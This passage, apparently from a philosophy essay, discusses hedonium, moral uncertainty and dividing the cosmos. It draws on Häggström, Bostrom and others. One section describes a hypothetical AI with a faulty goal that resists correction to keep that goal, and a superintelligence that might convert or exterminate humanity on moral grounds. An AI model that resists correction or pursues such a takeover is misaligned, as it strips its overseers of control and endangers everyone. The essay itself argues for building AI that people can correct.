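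A mistake of that kind could fill space with machines that feel nothing. Each of the short cuts that make hedonium cheaper is a bet about what pleasure requires. Suppose four short cuts each multiply the yield by ten, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of leaving the pleasure intact. If an AI takes all four, the expected yield rises by a factor of

$$0.8^4 \times 10^4 = 4{,}096,$$

but the chance that anything feels pleasure falls to about 41 per cent. An AI that maximised expected pleasure, and had to commit itself without further tests, would take them all. It would take any tenfold short cut with more than a 10 per cent chance of working. An AI that was certain of a faulty definition wouldn't even recognise the gamble.

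A galaxy filled with unfeeling circuits should worry hedonists at least as much as their critics. Real hedonium would contain pleasure, which most critics value, though they also want much else. The unfeeling circuits would contain nothing that either side values, and hedonists would lose more because they expected the galaxy to be worth far more.

The AI might also resist correction. Häggström describes a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips, so it usually keeps the goal it has. An AI with a faulty definition of pleasure would likewise reject a better one, because by its own definition the change would reduce pleasure. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on such failures, notes that when one of them causes human extinction, "We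 don't get a second try".

A hedonist therefore has a strong reason not to give this goal to a powerful AI. It would be safer to build one that lets people correct it, and to use it to study pleasure first.

### If morality told a machine to replace us

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise a bad goal and abandon it. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligence would surpass us at everything, including ethical reasoning, and so wouldn't kill us all to make paperclips. Häggström replies that a machine whose only goal was to win at Go could understand that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure without caring about it.

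Moral insight would change the machine's goal only if there is an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. Häggström calls this idea the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out.

Even this wouldn't make us safe, because the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism. In that case, a machine built to make paperclips and a machine built to protect us would both abandon those goals and convert us into hedonium, even if their programmers had made no mistakes.

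Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, adds the bleaker possibility that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. The greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering would then be zero, and a perfectly moral AI would try to exterminate everything that feels. It is hard to believe that no possible mind could have a good life, but Häggström's point doesn't depend on the example being likely. If a machine does whatever morality requires, our survival depends on what that is, and we don't know that it includes keeping us.

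### A one-in-ten chance that hedonism is true

Someone who doubts hedonism may still think it has some chance of being true. Suppose she gives it a 10 per cent probability and gives the other 90 per cent to pluralism, on which hedonium is worthless without other goods. (Many pluralists would give it some value.) A common way to decide is to multiply the value each theory gives an option by the probability of that theory, and add the results:

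| Option | Value if hedonism is true | Value if pluralism is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert everything to hedonium | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Convert nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Conversion has a hundred times the expected value of not converting, although she thinks it would probably destroy everything of value. With these figures, it would have the higher expected value whenever the probability that hedonism is true exceeds 0.1 per cent.

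But the calculation assumes that the theories measure value in the same unit. Hedonism provides no way to convert units of pleasure into units of a pluralist's love or knowledge, so a pluralist could insist that losing civilisation is worth minus a billion. Other theories can dominate the calculation in the same way. Suppose she moves 1 percentage point of her credence from pluralism to a view on which the project's accidental suffering makes it worth minus 100 million. The expected value of conversion falls from 100,000 to −900,000, so her decision now depends on a theory she thinks is almost certainly false.

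Shulman and Bostrom recognise that, depending on how we handle uncertainty about the value of creating new beings, we might have to spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if we think this is unlikely to be the best use of our resources. They find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans, even if we think the super-beneficiaries should probably have everything.

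One way to reach their conclusion is to put the theories on an equal footing, by scoring each theory's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. Converting everything then scores 0.1, and converting nothing scores 0.9. Now add a third option, in which 99.99 per cent of resources go to hedonium and 0.01 per cent to everyone else. Hedonists rate this at 0.9999. If pluralists rate it at 0.9, its overall score is

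$$0.1 \times 0.9999 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.91,$$

which makes it narrowly the best. If they rated it at 0.88, converting nothing would win. This method prevents a theory from winning merely by claiming enormous stakes, but it also ignores the stakes when they really are enormous.

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability. If a simple majority decides everything, the pluralists, with 90 of the 100 seats, win every vote and hedonism has no influence. Suppose instead that the delegates bargain, and a lottery weighted by seats gives one side everything if they fail to agree. Hedonists then have a 10 per cent chance of getting the whole universe, so they should accept any deal that gives them more than 10 per cent of it. Pluralists should accept any deal they consider at least 90 per cent as good as having everything.

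If 0.01 per cent of the universe is enough to satisfy pluralists, any reserve between 0.01 per cent and 90 per cent suits both sides. The parliament supports a compromise but doesn't determine how large the reserve should be. If pluralists instead think value grows in proportion to resources, they need at least 90 per cent of the universe, and no deal is better for both sides than the lottery. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views like this in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the "Better Futures" series from the research organisation Forethought. The gains from compromise come almost entirely from people who can be satisfied with less than everything.

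She could also limit how much value an outcome can have under any theory. In the first table, capping the value of hedonium at anything below 10,000 would make converting nothing the better choice. Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't help, because 10 per cent isn't very small. An absolute rule against killing people wouldn't help either, because it would still allow her to convert an empty galaxy.

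### Dividing the cosmos

Writers have proposed several ways to share the universe. Bostrom suggests keeping one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans, animals and their descendants, and turning about a hundred billion others into hedonium. Pearce's compromise, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, is to have hedonium only outside the inhabited region, which he calls inelegant in theory but effective in practice. Shulman and Bostrom discuss giving 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

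| Proposal | Share reserved | Kept by a maximiser of total pleasure | Kept by a pluralist whose value grows in proportion to resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One galaxy in a hundred billion | 99.999999999% | 0.000000001% |
| Pearce | An island or archipelago of unspecified size | Nearly everything | Almost nothing |
| Shulman and Bostrom | One part in 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.01%, plus whatever the super-beneficiaries value and achieve |

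Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human perspective, their arrangement might be over 90 per cent as good as humans having everything. Their guess is reasonable, because even 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output would give each person alive today about 4.6 trillion watts, roughly a quarter of the power humanity now uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider 20 billion galaxies to be within our reach, and 0.01 per cent of those is two million. Pluralists might also mind this division less than the others, because super-beneficiaries could have friendships and make discoveries.

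Bostrom says that someone could choose the preserve and still place great weight on morality. Häggström objects that the preserve is harder to justify than it looks. He argues that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to the choice, since it is the same either way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, where the preserve might hold $10^{24}$ thriving beings in place of $10^{45}$ even happier ones. What happens elsewhere doesn't excuse that loss, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that billions of other people are still alive. Häggström nevertheless admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

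He is right about a programmer who is sure of hedonistic utilitarianism and can choose either future with a single keystroke. But suppose others could stop her, and offering to spare one galaxy in a hundred billion raises her chance of converting the rest from 50 per cent to 51 per cent. The offer then increases the expected amount of hedonium by about 2 per cent. A hedonist can therefore defend the preserve as a compromise, though not as the best outcome.

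Pearce expects most people who reject hedonium to accept his version of the bargain because they don't care what happens to lifeless matter far away. He says a person today would probably shrug if asked whether she would mind a rock on the far side of the moon becoming utilitronium. But her indifference to one rock is weak evidence that she would accept the bargain, since she might still object to converting every rock outside her own region, which would prevent her descendants from ever settling anywhere else.

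Negative utilitarians would want assurances about suffering before agreeing to any of these plans. Shulman and Bostrom say that a consensus policy should include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. Such measures could take few resources. Suppose again that a galaxy has 99 units of energy in hedonium and one in dolorium, with equal yields. If the colonists use one unit for inspections and this cuts dolorium to 0.01 units, 98.99 units are left for hedonium. A classical utilitarian's total rises from 98 to 98.98. For someone who gives pain 1,000 times the weight of pleasure, the total rises from −901 to about 89, so she now prefers this galaxy to an empty one. Someone who thinks no amount of bliss can outweigh any of the remaining agony would still prefer the empty galaxy.

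People who believe in rights have less reason to object to hedonium in places where nobody lives, since making it there needn't kill or rob anyone. Their main question would be who may agree to dividing up space in this way. Some would say that unclaimed galaxies belong to everyone, including people not yet born, and that no single generation has the right to give them away.

The agreement would also have to last. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the human share, and compare this with how societies support the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent. Most of us would be disturbed if parents engineered their children to support a privileged minority. Without a safeguard like this, though, a strict maximiser of total pleasure would have a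 reason to take the last 0.01 per cent as soon as it safely could.
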